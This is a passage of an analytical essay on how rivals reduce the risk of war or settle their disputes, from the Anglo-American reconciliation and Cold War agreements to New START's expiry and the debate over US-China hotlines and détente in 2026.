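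Six cases are too few to establish which feature mattered, especially since the features usually occur together. Governments may also keep a measure narrow because they expect relations to worsen, and that expectation, rather than the narrowness, could explain why the measure lasts. And these cases are well known because something conspicuously lasted or failed. A fairer sample would include proposals that never became agreements, such as Reagan's proposal for a direct military link, the Obama administration's attempt to start talks between the American and Chinese militaries on strategic stability, and the Trump administration's invitation to China to join American and Russian negotiators in Vienna, which China did not attend.

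## What it takes to end a rivalry by political settlement

The hotline and the naval agreement lasted partly because they left the main quarrels between Washington and Moscow alone. Yet Jervis blamed most wars on such quarrels. He found it hard to name even one war in which both sides would have preferred to return to the prewar peace as soon as the fighting began. If he was right, better communication would have prevented few past wars. Most of those wars came before nuclear weapons and missile warning systems, so the record may understate the danger of accidents today. Even so, it is a strong reason for rivals to settle their quarrels if they can.

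### Four stages of reconciliation

In 1978 the economist Kenneth Boulding called the goal stable peace, meaning that war has become so unlikely that nobody on either side considers it when making decisions. In *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010), the political scientist Charles Kupchan looked for cases that met this standard. His tests include an undefended border, no war plans against the other country, and no alarm when it spends more on defence.

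The "long peace" between the United States and the Soviet Union fails these tests, because both had war plans ready and deterrence was the main reason they did not fight. Kupchan also leaves out the American reconciliation with Germany and Japan after 1945, because the victors had occupied both countries and replaced their governments. He studied how rivals make peace without one conquering the other, and found that they usually go through four stages.

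The process begins with unilateral accommodation. A state with more enemies than it can handle makes a concession to one of them, such as giving way in a border dispute or withdrawing troops from a contested area. It has to give up something valuable that it cannot easily take back, which a government planning an attack would be unwilling to do. A state gives up nothing by offering an assurance over a hotline, so the assurance is much weaker evidence of its intentions.

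Kupchan illustrates this with a scene from the film *The Hunt for Red October*. An American submarine captain is tracking a Soviet submarine whose commander may want to defect. The American reverses his propeller, and the noise gives away his position. The Soviet commander sees that someone about to fire would be unlikely to do this, so he does not prepare to fire. The American can take this risk because he is within firing range. Kupchan found that among states, too, the stronger one usually makes the first concession. It can survive a rebuff, and its rival is less likely to mistake the offer for desperation.

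If the rival responds in kind, the two move on to reciprocal restraint. Each now makes concessions expecting something in return, and they often put off the hardest disputes until they know each other better. In the Iroquois Confederation, an alliance of five Native American nations, a nation with a grievance that nobody could resolve sometimes stayed away from the council for a year or two.

Leaders usually handle these early stages quietly, since opponents at home may accuse them of selling out to the enemy. Once the concessions have held for some time, social ties grow as officials meet routinely, companies invest, and tourists and students travel. More people then have a stake in good relations. In the last stage, politicians and newspapers begin to describe the other country as a partner or even as family.

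Trade plays a smaller part in this account than many people expect. In a talk about the book, Kupchan said that in many of his cases peace grew while commercial ties weakened. Diplomats started the reconciliations, and companies helped deepen them. Reconciliation also did not require both countries to be democracies. Brazil and Argentina began to make peace in 1979, when military juntas ruled them both.

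Kupchan's opening chapter, published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Excerpt*, treats compatible social orders and a common culture as necessary for stable peace, which would rule out many rivals. If two societies distribute power and wealth very differently, closer contact threatens the position of some groups, who organise to stop it. The cultural condition is harder to apply, because Kupchan accepts that reconciliation can lead peoples to see each other as kin. A common culture may therefore be a result of peace as well as a cause. Half of his twenty cases are failures, and domestic opponents wrecked most of those.

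### Britain and the United States, 1895 to 1906

Kupchan's main example is the reconciliation between Britain and the United States, which had fought two wars and come close to several more. He considers it the only time one leading world power has peacefully given way to another.

The reconciliation between Britain and the United States began with a dispute over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana. In 1895 the United States demanded that Britain submit the matter to arbitration, arguing that European powers should not expand in the Americas. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, refused. President Grover Cleveland then asked Congress to fund an American commission to determine the border, and some Americans talked of war. The Admiralty told the cabinet that it lacked the ships to fight the United States. Britain was also worried about Germany and trouble in South Africa,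 and Salisbury accepted arbitration.

The concession was smaller than it looked. Britain had accepted that Washington had a say in the matter, but in 1899 the arbitrators gave Britain about nine-tenths of the disputed land.

Over the next few years the British and American governments tested each other on smaller questions, such as fishing rights in the Bering Sea. In 1897 they signed a treaty to send future disputes to arbitration, but the US Senate rejected it by three votes. According to Kupchan, Britain was the only country that supported the United States when it went to war with Spain in 1898.

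Britain and the United States left their hardest disputes until last. An 1850 treaty barred either country from exclusive control of a canal across Central America. Britain gave up that protection in 1901, which cleared the way for an American canal in Panama. Two years later a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and an English judge settled the border between Alaska and Canada. The English judge sided with the Americans, so part of what Britain conceded for the sake of reconciliation was land that Canada claimed. The two Canadians refused to sign the award.

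Social ties had been growing since 1898. Until then the British cabinet had kept some of its concessions from the public, fearing an outcry if people learned that the Royal Navy was leaving the western Atlantic, but now it encouraged public support. Business groups formed on both sides of the ocean, shipping lines opened, and magazines carried friendly articles. British writers who had once looked down on Americans began to call them Anglo-Saxon brethren. By about 1903 President Theodore Roosevelt was comparing a war with Britain to a civil war. The last British regular troops left Canada in 1906.

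Even this case does not pass all of Kupchan's tests. In 1930 the US Army and Navy approved War Plan Red, a plan for war with the British Empire that included an invasion of Canada, but hardly anyone expected to use it. Whether anyone thinks a war might happen is apparently a better guide to relations than whether a plan for it exists.

Historians also disagree about why Britain gave way, and some attribute its concessions more to weakness than to goodwill. *Surrendering supremacy in the Western Hemisphere* (1996), a thesis on these years, concludes that the balance of power left Britain no choice. *Great Britain and the United States in the Far East, 1895–1903* attributes the American victories over Venezuela, the canal and Alaska to power and strategic advantage. It adds that the British hardly resented these victories, partly because they believed in a vague community of interest with the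 Americans.

The Admiralty's warning supports that interpretation and is hard to reconcile with Kupchan's point that a concession reassures a rival because it looks optional. But Britain still had the world's largest navy and could have resisted the United States, though that would have left it exposed elsewhere. It chose to give way to Washington and concentrate on Germany.

The outcome also depended on what the United States wanted. After getting its way on the canal and the Alaskan border, it did not demand Canada. Britain could live without what it gave up, and its concessions satisfied the United States. Neither was true when Britain tried to conciliate Hitler in the 1930s.

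### Disputes settled while the Cold War went on

Washington and Moscow reached no settlement that complete before the late 1980s, but they did settle some disputes. Austria was the clearest success. American, British, French and Soviet troops had occupied the country since 1945, and talks about leaving had gone on for years. In April 1955 Austrian leaders assured Moscow that their country would stay neutral. On 15 May the four powers signed the Austrian State Treaty, which restored Austria's independence and banned any union with Germany. They withdrew their troops by the end of October.

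The wider rivalry hardly paused. West Germany had joined NATO earlier that month, and the Soviet Union and its allies founded the Warsaw Pact the day before the Austrian treaty. In November 1956 Soviet tanks crushed an uprising in Hungary, just across Austria's border. Some 180,000 Hungarians fled to Austria, but Moscow left Austria alone.

Each alliance cared more about keeping Austria out of the other than about having it as a member, so both could accept its neutrality. Germany was too valuable for the same bargain. When Stalin proposed a united, neutral Germany in 1952, Western governments turned him down, and historians still argue about whether he meant it.

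Berlin was a more dangerous dispute than Austria, and the four powers only partly resolved it. The superpowers had risked war over the city in 1948 and 1961, because the Soviet Union and East Germany could cut the roads and railways to its western half. In an agreement of September 1971, the Soviet Union promised that civilian traffic between West Berlin and West Germany would move freely, and the Western powers confirmed that West Berlin was not part of West Germany. The negotiators could not agree whether they were discussing the whole city or only its western sectors, so they left the question open by writing "the relevant area".

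Linkage helped produce this agreement. In 1970 West Germany had signed a treaty with Moscow that accepted Europe's existing borders, but Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, refused to seek ratification until the four powers reached an agreement on Berlin. Moscow wanted the border treaty badly enough to make concessions on access. The Berlin Wall stayed up, and East German guards kept shooting at people who tried to cross it, but the city never again brought the superpowers close to war.

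The Helsinki Final Act, which 35 governments signed in August 1975, dealt with borders across Europe. Soviet leaders had long wanted the West to accept the frontiers left by the Second World War. Western governments agreed not to violate them, but insisted that countries could still change borders peacefully and by agreement. In return, the communist governments promised to respect human rights and allow more contact between people in East and West. The signatories also agreed to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, so the Final Act combined a partial settlement with a confidence-building measure.

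The Helsinki Final Act was a political commitment with no legal force, and the two sides valued different parts of it. Soviet leaders celebrated the pledge on borders. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague took up the pledge on human rights and formed groups to report violations, and many went to prison for it. As the dispute over territory eased, the dispute over how communist governments treated their citizens intensified.

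All three agreements concerned particular places or obligations, which made them easier to apply than the broad pledges of good conduct from 1972 and 1973. They removed several likely causes of war. But Soviet troops still kept Eastern Europe in the Soviet alliance, Germany remained divided, and each superpower still regarded the other's political system as a threat.

### What the two sides settled between 1985 and 1991

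When Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, the Soviet Union had an ailing economy and a heavy military burden, much like the predicament Kupchan describes. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe. He also said that every nation should be free to choose its own system. The cuts visibly reduced Soviet military strength and made a surprise attack on Western Europe harder. When communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989, testing his promise of free choice, Gorbachev did not send troops to save them.

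The settlement over Germany followed in September 1990, in a treaty between the two German states and the four former occupying powers. It allowed East and West Germany to unite and the new country to choose its alliances, which meant it would stay in NATO. In return, Germany accepted its existing border with Poland, limited its armed forces to 370,000, and renounced nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Soviet troops would leave by the end of 1994, and NATO would not station foreign troops or nuclear weapons in the former East Germany. West Germany also provided about 15 billion marks in aid and credit, largely to house the returning soldiers.

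The ideological quarrel also faded in 1990. In March the Soviet Communist Party gave up its legal monopoly on power. In November the Soviet Union, the United States and the countries of Europe signed a declaration, the Charter of Paris, that committed them all to democracy as their only system of government.

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons but did not eliminate them, and people stopped expecting a nuclear war while both countries still had the weapons to fight one. The START treaty, signed in July 1991, allowed each country 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules, when both had more than 10,000. Relations had already changed by then. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the American and Soviet foreign ministers jointly condemned the invasion, although Iraq had been a Soviet client and the superpowers' arsenals were still enormous.

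Jervis wrote in 1991 that arms control had made unprecedented progress as the Soviet system became more liberal, and he doubted this was a coincidence. Obstacles that had been enormous under Brezhnev had vanished. He gave most of the credit to changes inside the Soviet Union, which had altered its whole foreign policy, and less to new technology, clever proposals or shifts in the balance of power.

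The timing supports Jervis's argument but does not rule out other explanations. An economic crisis could have led Gorbachev to seek both domestic reform and lower military spending. Jervis was careful not to claim that progress would have been impossible without the reforms, and the superpowers had signed important arms treaties in 1972, when Brezhnev was firmly in charge. Comparing 1972 with 1990 suggests that rivals can cap some weapons while their politics stay the same, but that a settlement on the scale of 1990 needs at least one government to change what it wants.

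People still disagree about whether the Cold War ended in a settlement or a Soviet defeat. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow from 1987 to 1991, has argued that the two governments negotiated its end on terms that served both. The Soviet Union broke up afterwards, in December 1991, mainly because of internal politics. But in his State of the Union address the following month, President George H. W. Bush told Congress that "by the grace of God, America won the Cold War." Some Americans who now want to win the contest with China have that victory in mind.

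Matlock has the stronger argument about dates, since the German treaty came more than a year before the Soviet collapse. A defeated country also does not usually negotiate limits on its opponent's ally. But the concessions were very unequal. Moscow gave up its allies, its position in Germany and its ideology, while Washington kept its alliance, which later grew. Gorbachev believed these were burdens his country was better off without, but many Russians later decided that he had given them away.

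People who believed the two countries had settled the Cold War together expected Russia to have a say in Europe's new order, while those who believed the United States had won thought it owed Russia little. The best-known dispute is over a February 1990 conversation in which US Secretary of State James Baker suggested to Gorbachev that NATO would not move "one inch" to the east. Russian leaders have since called this a promise. American officials reply that the conversation was about Germany, and the treaty that followed contained no limit on NATO's membership.

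### How relations with Russia went backwards

Kupchan gave his talk in April 2010, on the day that President Barack Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. He called Russia the "low-hanging fruit" among the countries that Obama was trying to engage. But he warned that the improvement in relations might be "a flash in the pan", and that even countries that have reached stable peace can become enemies again. The Soviet Union and China were close partners in the 1950s and open rivals by the early 1960s.

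The United States and Russia never reached stable peace. In 1994 they agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other, but either could reverse this within minutes, and both kept large arsenals for use against the other. Trade, travel and official contacts grew in the 1990s, as in Kupchan's third stage. But the new story about each other never took hold, particularly in Russia, where many people associated the decade with poverty and lost standing.

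The settlement of 1990 had also left out Ukraine, which was then part of the Soviet Union. In 1994, when Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, Russia, the United States and Britain pledged to respect its borders. NATO admitted ten formerly communist countries between 1999 and 2004, and in 2008 it declared that Ukraine and Georgia would one day join. In early 2014 protests drove Ukraine's pro-Russian president from office, and Russia then seized Crimea and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. The United States and its allies imposed sanctions, and NATO suspended practical cooperation with Russia. In February 2022 Russia invaded the rest of the country.

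Some scholars blame NATO's enlargement, which they think any Russian government would have seen as a threat. Others blame Vladimir Putin's ambition to control Russia's neighbours, and point out that those neighbours sought NATO membership because they feared Russian control. Both explanations can be partly true. Either way, Russia broke its written promise to Ukraine, and a later Russian leader did not keep to a settlement that an earlier one had accepted.

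The limits on nuclear weapons outlasted the friendship. New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and let each inspect the other's forces. The treaty took effect in 2011 and survived the break over Crimea. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes how President Joe Biden and Putin extended it for five years in early 2021, two weeks after Biden took office. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group, he cited US support for Ukraine. Russia promised to stay within the numerical limits but would not allow inspections.

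Putin also argued that the two countries had signed their earlier treaties in a climate of trust that no longer existed, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026). This is a weak argument against inspections, because negotiators include them when governments do not trust each other. Without inspections, each side has to guess at the other's forces, which Schelling thought would push both to build more.

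New START expired on 5 February 2026. The previous September, Putin had offered to observe its limits informally for another year. President Donald Trump called this a good idea, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington never formally replied. Trump said he wanted a better treaty, and his officials wanted it to cover all of Russia's nuclear weapons, including the shorter-range ones New START left out, and to deal with China's growing arsenal. China declined to take part. Six days after the treaty lapsed, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Moscow would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

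The United States and Russia have no binding limits on their long-range nuclear forces, and each side's restraint depends on what it thinks the other plans to do. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster if Washington began a build-up. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that the two countries still carry out a range of risk reduction measures from the Cold War.

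Russia has tied new talks on nuclear limits to its political dispute with the United States. In June 2026 its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that a full dialogue on strategic stability would require, among other things, a change in American policy towards Russia, according to Российская газета's *Рябков* (2026). Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov later went further at the Doha Forum. He doubted that reviving the old agreements would be useful at all, and said that Moscow also had to consider French plans for nuclear deterrence in Europe, as reported in Kommersant's *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США*.

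On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration reaffirming that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). They set no limits and no timetable. The declaration also left out the war in Ukraine (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The next day Ryabkov said that the summit could be a starting point, but that he saw no grounds to expect negotiations soon.

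## Whether a safer rivalry becomes a longer or bolder one

Critics of diplomacy like the Shenzhen declaration think it deals with a minor cause of war, and some fear it also does harm. Governments may act more boldly once they feel safer, or neglect their defences, and the measures may favour the stronger country. Some supporters instead expect regular contact to slowly turn rivals into partners.

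### Accidents compared with quarrels

Jervis looked for inadvertent wars and found hardly any. Many governments have regretted a war after losing it, but most expected to gain something when it began. People who worry about pre-emptive attack usually cite the outbreak of the First World War, but Jervis thought that history was too ambiguous to prove much.

Jervis blamed most wars on competing desires for territory or dominance, on hostile nationalism and other ideologies, and on calculations that fighting would be worthwhile. He also thought long spirals of hostility had caused more wars than sudden panic. Arms controllers studied the fear that builds up in a crisis, but they rarely asked whether American policy was making the Soviet Union less secure year after year. Soviet officials used to complain that Americans thought too much about weapons and too little about the wider relationship,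 and Jervis largely agreed.

The same complaint applies to Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. Swaine (2026), in *Will China and the United States Pursue Strategic Stability?*, sees a growing chance of a severe crisis there because of the erosion of an old understanding. Washington maintained a credible "One China" policy, which withholds recognition from Taiwan as a separate state, and Beijing maintained a credible preference for peaceful unification. If each government now doubts the other's commitment, a better hotline will not restore that understanding.

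The usual reply is that a nuclear war would be so much worse than earlier wars that even a small chance of one deserves attention. Jervis accepted much of this. He thought it was hard to see how an enormously destructive war could start unless at least one side believed it was coming anyway and preferred to strike first. States with nuclear weapons therefore have fewer reasons to choose war, and more of the remaining danger comes from fear and error.

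In 1960 Herman Kahn ranked this danger low among the possible causes of war, because he expected leaders who were in control of events to draw back from launching a nuclear attack. But in 1962 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 over Cuba without authorisation, which showed that leaders are not always in control.

The two positions are compatible. Political quarrels bring rivals into a crisis, while weapons and communications affect how likely the crisis is to end in war. A government can work on both, unless its work on one makes the other worse.

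### Whether safety makes governments bolder

In the mid-1960s the American political scientist Glenn Snyder described the stability-instability paradox, the idea that safety from all-out war makes smaller conflicts more tempting. If neither of two nuclear powers can gain by striking first, a threat to answer a minor attack with all-out war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A government that wants to seize an island or arm a rebel movement therefore has less to fear. The strategist Colin Gray concluded in 1980 that the United States could not accept that much stability, because it might need to use nuclear weapons first.

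Schelling and Halperin noticed the problem in 1961, in a passage Jervis quotes. They wrote that if fear of total war helps prevent local wars, agreements that reduce this fear may lead to more local wars. They thought this could be "a reasonable price" for more confidence that a local war would stay local.

Whether the trade-off is reasonable depends on how much bolder governments become. Suppose, for illustration, that two rivals have a serious crisis every five years and that each crisis has a 2% chance of ending in nuclear war. Over 40 years they have eight crises, and the total chance of nuclear war is about 15%. A measure that halves the danger of each crisis cuts the total to about 8%. But if leaders feel safer and get into twice as many crises, the total returns to about 15%. It also returns to about 15% if crises are no more frequent but the rivalry lasts 80 years.

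People who live where the smaller wars happen may also judge the harm differently. In the 1970s the superpowers avoided fighting each other but armed opposing sides in Angola and the Horn of Africa.

Jervis thought the paradox had limits. Leaders know that violence can spread in ways nobody planned, which makes them cautious about even a small war. Schelling called a threat that relies on this risk "the threat that leaves something to chance." A government can make such a threat without intending to start a nuclear war, because both sides know they might lose control.

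Jervis also argued that successful arms control would eventually be "self limiting". Leaders use the danger of escalation to put pressure on each other. If agreements made crises much safer, leaders would have to act more boldly to create the same pressure. They would also feel freer to start confrontations and work less hard to prevent them. But he thought this point was a long way off and doubted any agreement could reach it, because military organisations are too complex and people too unpredictable. He noted in 1991 that the superpowers had gone more than 25 years without a major crisis, which suggests leaders still thought confrontations were dangerous, though his count leaves out the nuclear alert of October 1973.

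India and Pakistan are a common example of the paradox. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and within a year Pakistani troops had crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil. If anything made Pakistan bolder, it was probably its new weapons, since the hotline between the two armies had existed since the 1970s. The paradox is therefore a stronger argument against making nuclear forces secure than against giving officers a way to talk.

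Communication could still have a milder effect of the same kind. Stokes and Cooper (2020), in *Thinking Strategically About Sino-American Crisis Management Mechanisms*, worry about China's "grey zone" operations, which pressure other countries without open fighting. Beijing has accepted rules for encounters with the American armed forces, where it fears losing control of events. It has resisted similar rules for its coast guard and maritime militia, and has avoided agreements with nearly all its weaker neighbours. If Chinese leaders become more confident that the United States will not escalate, they may push these neighbours harder. Stokes and Cooper therefore suggest that Washington prioritise rules that include the neighbours, and perhaps make such rules a condition for new bilateral ones with China.

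In *A deeper look at US-China security competition*, Hussain (2026) applies the paradox to China's new missile silos and submarines, which he thinks encourage low-level coercion in the western Pacific. He exaggerates when he describes China as reaching nuclear parity with the United States, since the arsenal he projects for 2030, up to 1,000 warheads, would still be much smaller than America's. But the paradox does not require parity, only that China have enough weapons to retaliate after an attack.

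Some recent near misses are hard to blame on a feeling of safety. Kurt Campbell describes two in *The U.S.-China Crisis Waiting to Happen* (Foreign Affairs, 2025). In June 2023 a Chinese warship crossed 150 yards in front of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait, and that October a Chinese fighter flew within ten feet of an American bomber at night. Beijing had suspended several military talks with Washington at the time, yet neither Chinese crew was careful. The crews may have had other reasons to rely on American restraint.

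Political concessions can also make a rival bolder. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution warned that Trump's sympathy for Xi's position on Taiwan would encourage China to press the island harder, according to Semafor's *The US and China's delicate, new equilibrium*. A Foreign Affairs article, summarised that November by the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika, makes a similar claim about the truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. According to the article, Washington then held back arms for Taiwan, sent fewer warships through the Taiwan Strait and gave Japan and the Philippines only muted support, while Beijing put more pressure on its neighbours. If the article is right, political accommodation caused this, and a hotline would not have had the same effect.

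### Managing the rivalry or winning it

The charge of complacency comes mostly from people who think the United States should try to win. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on China, made this case in *No Substitute for Victory* (2024). They argued that President Biden's policy of "managing competition" made calm relations with Beijing an end in themselves and produced little except complacency.

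For Pottinger and Gallagher, winning would mean that China's rulers gave up trying to prevail over the United States in a hot or cold war. They also hoped the Chinese people would explore other forms of government. They wanted Washington to accept more friction, raise defence spending from about 3% of national income to 4% or 5%, and end China's normal trading status.

Their main historical evidence is détente. They write that while the United States cut its defence budget, the Soviet Union gave no warning of Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973, helped communists in Angola, Portugal and Vietnam, and built up its own forces. They quote the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who suggested that Moscow may have used détente to keep the West complacent until Soviet military power caught up. They add that when Carter tried to separate arms control from Soviet conduct elsewhere, the Soviet Union became more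 aggressive and Congress lost faith in the missile treaty he had negotiated.

*Pottinger and Gallagher Reply*, a response to critics, argues that communist dictatorships become more aggressive as they grow more comfortable. It cites Richard Pipes, a historian who served in Reagan's White House and thought the Soviet government would become less aggressive only in response to failure and worries about its ability to govern. If the same is true of China, a calm relationship gives Beijing time to repair its economy and become more dangerous.

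Rush Doshi, who had worked on China policy in Biden's White House, responded in *What Does America Want From China?*, a set of replies by him, Weiss and colleagues. He thought "strategic reassurance", which would resolve the fundamental disagreements, was unlikely, but he had more hope for "tactical reassurance" on specific issues, such as explaining to Beijing what Washington was and was not doing about Taiwan. He also argued that talks make the United States more competitive because allies are more willing to support a country that behaves responsibly.

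Doshi pointed out that Biden's officials had tightened controls on semiconductor exports and sent Taiwan weapons from American stocks while they increased their diplomacy with Beijing. He also warned that if China's leaders believed Washington wanted total victory, they would have little reason to hold back.

Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist, and James Steinberg, a former deputy secretary of state, replied that the strategy would revive "rollback", the 1950s policy of trying to push back Soviet power. They wrote that rollback had brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. They also thought that outside pressure was as likely to strengthen authoritarian rule in China as to weaken it.

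Pottinger and Gallagher treat the political promises of détente and its safety rules as a single policy. The promises had little effect, but little evidence suggests that the hotline or the naval agreement made Americans complacent. US defence spending fell in the early 1970s largely because the war in Vietnam was ending. When Reagan raised it sharply in the 1980s, the hotline still worked and the two navies still held their reviews. Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983 and proposed adding a fax machine to the hotline two months later.

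Reagan's example therefore shows that a government can try to win a rivalry while making it safer, but not that the same approach would work against China. ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?* points out that Reagan's policy brought the superpowers close to nuclear war in 1983 and later needed a willing partner in Gorbachev. Xi, by contrast, has complained that nobody in the Soviet Communist Party was man enough to resist its dissolution.

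Historians also disagree about who gained from détente. According to the Hoover Institution's *Things Not Foreseen at Paris*, Kissinger's more sophisticated academic critics no longer argue that the Soviet Union gained more from it, but complain that he saw every issue in terms of the contest with Moscow.

A more modest version of the complacency argument is that people may rely on channels that do not work. According to a 2022 commentary from the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, another hotline to Beijing would give "false hope" of resolving disputes faster in a crisis. David Sedney, who negotiated the existing military link for the Pentagon, told Fortune (2023) that Chinese officials answered American test calls and accepted holiday greetings but were very reluctant to use the line for anything substantive. American planners who expect Beijing to answer may therefore prepare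 too little for a crisis in which it does not.

The calmer relations since the Busan truce have not obviously made either government relax. Han (2026), in *The danger of newfound 'strategic stability' in US-China ties*, says both countries are working relentlessly to reduce their vulnerabilities. The United States wants to rebuild its manufacturing and secure its own supply of rare earths, the metals China restricted during the trade war, while China wants to depend less on foreign technology. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *A New and Dangerous Era for US-China Ties* predicts that Trump's détente will make American officials and business leaders more anxious about falling behind, which could cause a sudden return to tougher competition.

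### Why Beijing has often preferred uncertainty

China's armed forces were much weaker than those of the United States for most of the period since the Cold War, and many Chinese officers suspected that American safety proposals would keep them that way. Campbell writes that Beijing shared this fear. He adds that it also saw a code of conduct for military encounters as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" that would let the United States keep sending ships and aircraft close to China, knowing how to get out of any crisis that followed.

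In June 2023 Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, asked why incidents with foreign ships and aircraft all happened near China and not near other countries. According to Breaking Defense, he said the best way to prevent them was for those ships and aircraft to stay away. The United States answers that its forces operate in international waters and airspace.

Uncertainty can also help a weaker country deter a stronger one. If American commanders do not know how a Chinese pilot will react, or whether anyone in Beijing will answer the telephone, they may keep their aircraft further away. Michael Green, a former White House official, told The Christian Science Monitor in March 2023, "They want us to be anxious and nervous." This uncertainty is another threat that leaves something to chance, and a reliable hotline would weaken it.

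Some Chinese scholars describe silence as a deliberate tactic. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* quotes Wang Xue of Nanjing University as writing that China refuses and delays calls to show resolve. Beijing did not respond when President Bill Clinton tried to make contact in 1999 after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. But China has at least six hotlines along its disputed border with India, and local commanders can use them immediately. Most other Chinese hotlines require approval from above and allow up to 48 hours for a response.

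The Jamestown Foundation concludes that when Beijing does not answer, its leaders see no immediate danger of escalation. Relying on this would be risky for Washington, because Beijing would also be silent if officials were waiting for permission or leaders could not agree on what to say. Evan Medeiros, a former White House adviser whom Stokes and Cooper quote, blames China's collective decision-making for the hotlines' poor record.

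This uncertainty also harms China. Its pilots can die in a collision, as one did in 2001, and secrecy gives American planners a reason to assume the worst and buy more weapons. As China's navy grows and sails further from home, the balance of benefits may change for China, as it did for the Soviet Union.

But military strength may not be the only obstacle. Campbell notes that Beijing still resists these measures even though people now regard the two armed forces as comparable. He thinks the Communist Party guards its authority to make decisions in a crisis and sees agreed procedures as a threat to its control over the army. If he is right, China could become as strong as the United States and still prefer not to answer calls in a crisis.

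The United States could meet the Chinese objection by offering something in return, such as fewer reconnaissance flights near China's coast. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, an October 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, argues more generally that procedural "guardrails" will not be enough without reciprocal arrangements that reduce the sources of conflict. Cutting the flights would be a partial settlement, because the two governments would be bargaining over who may operate where. But Washington would learn less about Chinese forces and might seem to accept China's view of the law of the sea.

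Some Americans have similar suspicions about Chinese proposals. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to seek "constructive strategic stability". ChinaFile's *We Can Live with China (But Drop 'Constructive Strategic Stability')* warns that this phrase could become a trap, because Chinese officials and media will say that any American action they dislike violates it.

### Whether contact leads to a settlement

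Kupchan's successful cases give limited support to the hope that regular contact will end a rivalry. Visits, trade and routine meetings deepened the peace in those cases, but governments had usually made concessions first. The American and Soviet navies had been holding their reviews for more than a decade before Gorbachev changed Soviet policy and a settlement became possible. Familiar officials and working procedures may have made the settlement easier to negotiate, but they did not produce it.

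Contact can also increase suspicion. Campbell recalls a visit to Fort Hood, an army base in Texas, where American officers showed Chinese guests their tank training. A Chinese officer later described the demonstration as an attempt to intimidate the guests.

Something similar happened in a crisis simulation in the 2010s, according to an organiser writing in War on the Rocks. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines to show restraint. This alarmed the Chinese team, who thought the carrier was now harder to hit and in an ideal position to attack. Talking afterwards could correct such a mistake, but only if the Chinese players believed the explanation.

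China's choice of hotlines suggests that good relations often come before direct contact. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Beijing agreed to a naval hotline with Vietnam while their relations were friendly, but left calls from the Philippines unanswered during a dispute. At a meeting of scholars in Singapore in August 2026, which Han attended, a Chinese participant said that Americans negotiate to reach agreement, whereas China wants both sides to agree to be friendly before negotiating. Schelling had recommended nearly the opposite, that rivals admit their distrust and then look for common interests.

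Even so, Beijing now seems to hope that contact will improve American opinion. Sun Yun, who directs the Stimson Center's China programme, argued in Foreign Affairs in November 2026 that China wants trade deals and a friendlier description of the relationship so that Washington will be less inclined to see it as a mortal enemy. Taiwan's United Daily News, reporting on the article, notes that Xi has also invited 100,000 young Americans to visit or study in China over five years. But according to a longer summary of the article in Minval Politika, most Chinese strategists expect the next American president to return to a more hostile policy, and they see better relations today partly as a way to enter that contest from a stronger position.

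Other Chinese specialists are blunter. Chen Dongxiao, president of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, calls the present calm a "tactical truce", according to Minval Politika. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said more time would help China prepare for a final confrontation over Taiwan or another trade war.

In May 2026 a research institute attached to China's Ministry of State Security described relations with the United States as a "strategic stalemate". Mao Zedong had used the term in 1938 for the middle phase of a long war, when the weaker side builds up its strength before going on the offensive. War on the Rocks' *Lost in Translation* therefore treats the report as evidence that Beijing is preparing for a later phase of the struggle, though this inference may rely too heavily on one phrase. The American Conservative's *Marking Time in U.S.-China Relations* describes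 another view, in which a lasting stalemate would require both countries to accept that the gap in power has narrowed and to respect each other's most important interests.

The Atlantic Council's *The myth of US-China stability* says that Trump's officials also want to avoid a confrontation while they build up American military and industrial strength. As long as each government expects its position to improve relative to the other's, neither has much reason to start a war soon. They can hardly both be right, though, and the calm could become less stable if one of them decides that its position will get worse.

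### What would tell these views apart

These views lead to different expectations, although few of them are easy to test.

| View | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction works while a rivalry continues | Leaders use channels after incidents, and some crises end sooner with the dispute unchanged | Leaders ignore the channels, or escalate after using them |
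| Political conflict causes nearly all the danger | The risk of war follows disputes such as Taiwan, whatever channels exist | A false alarm brings two countries close to war while their relations are good |
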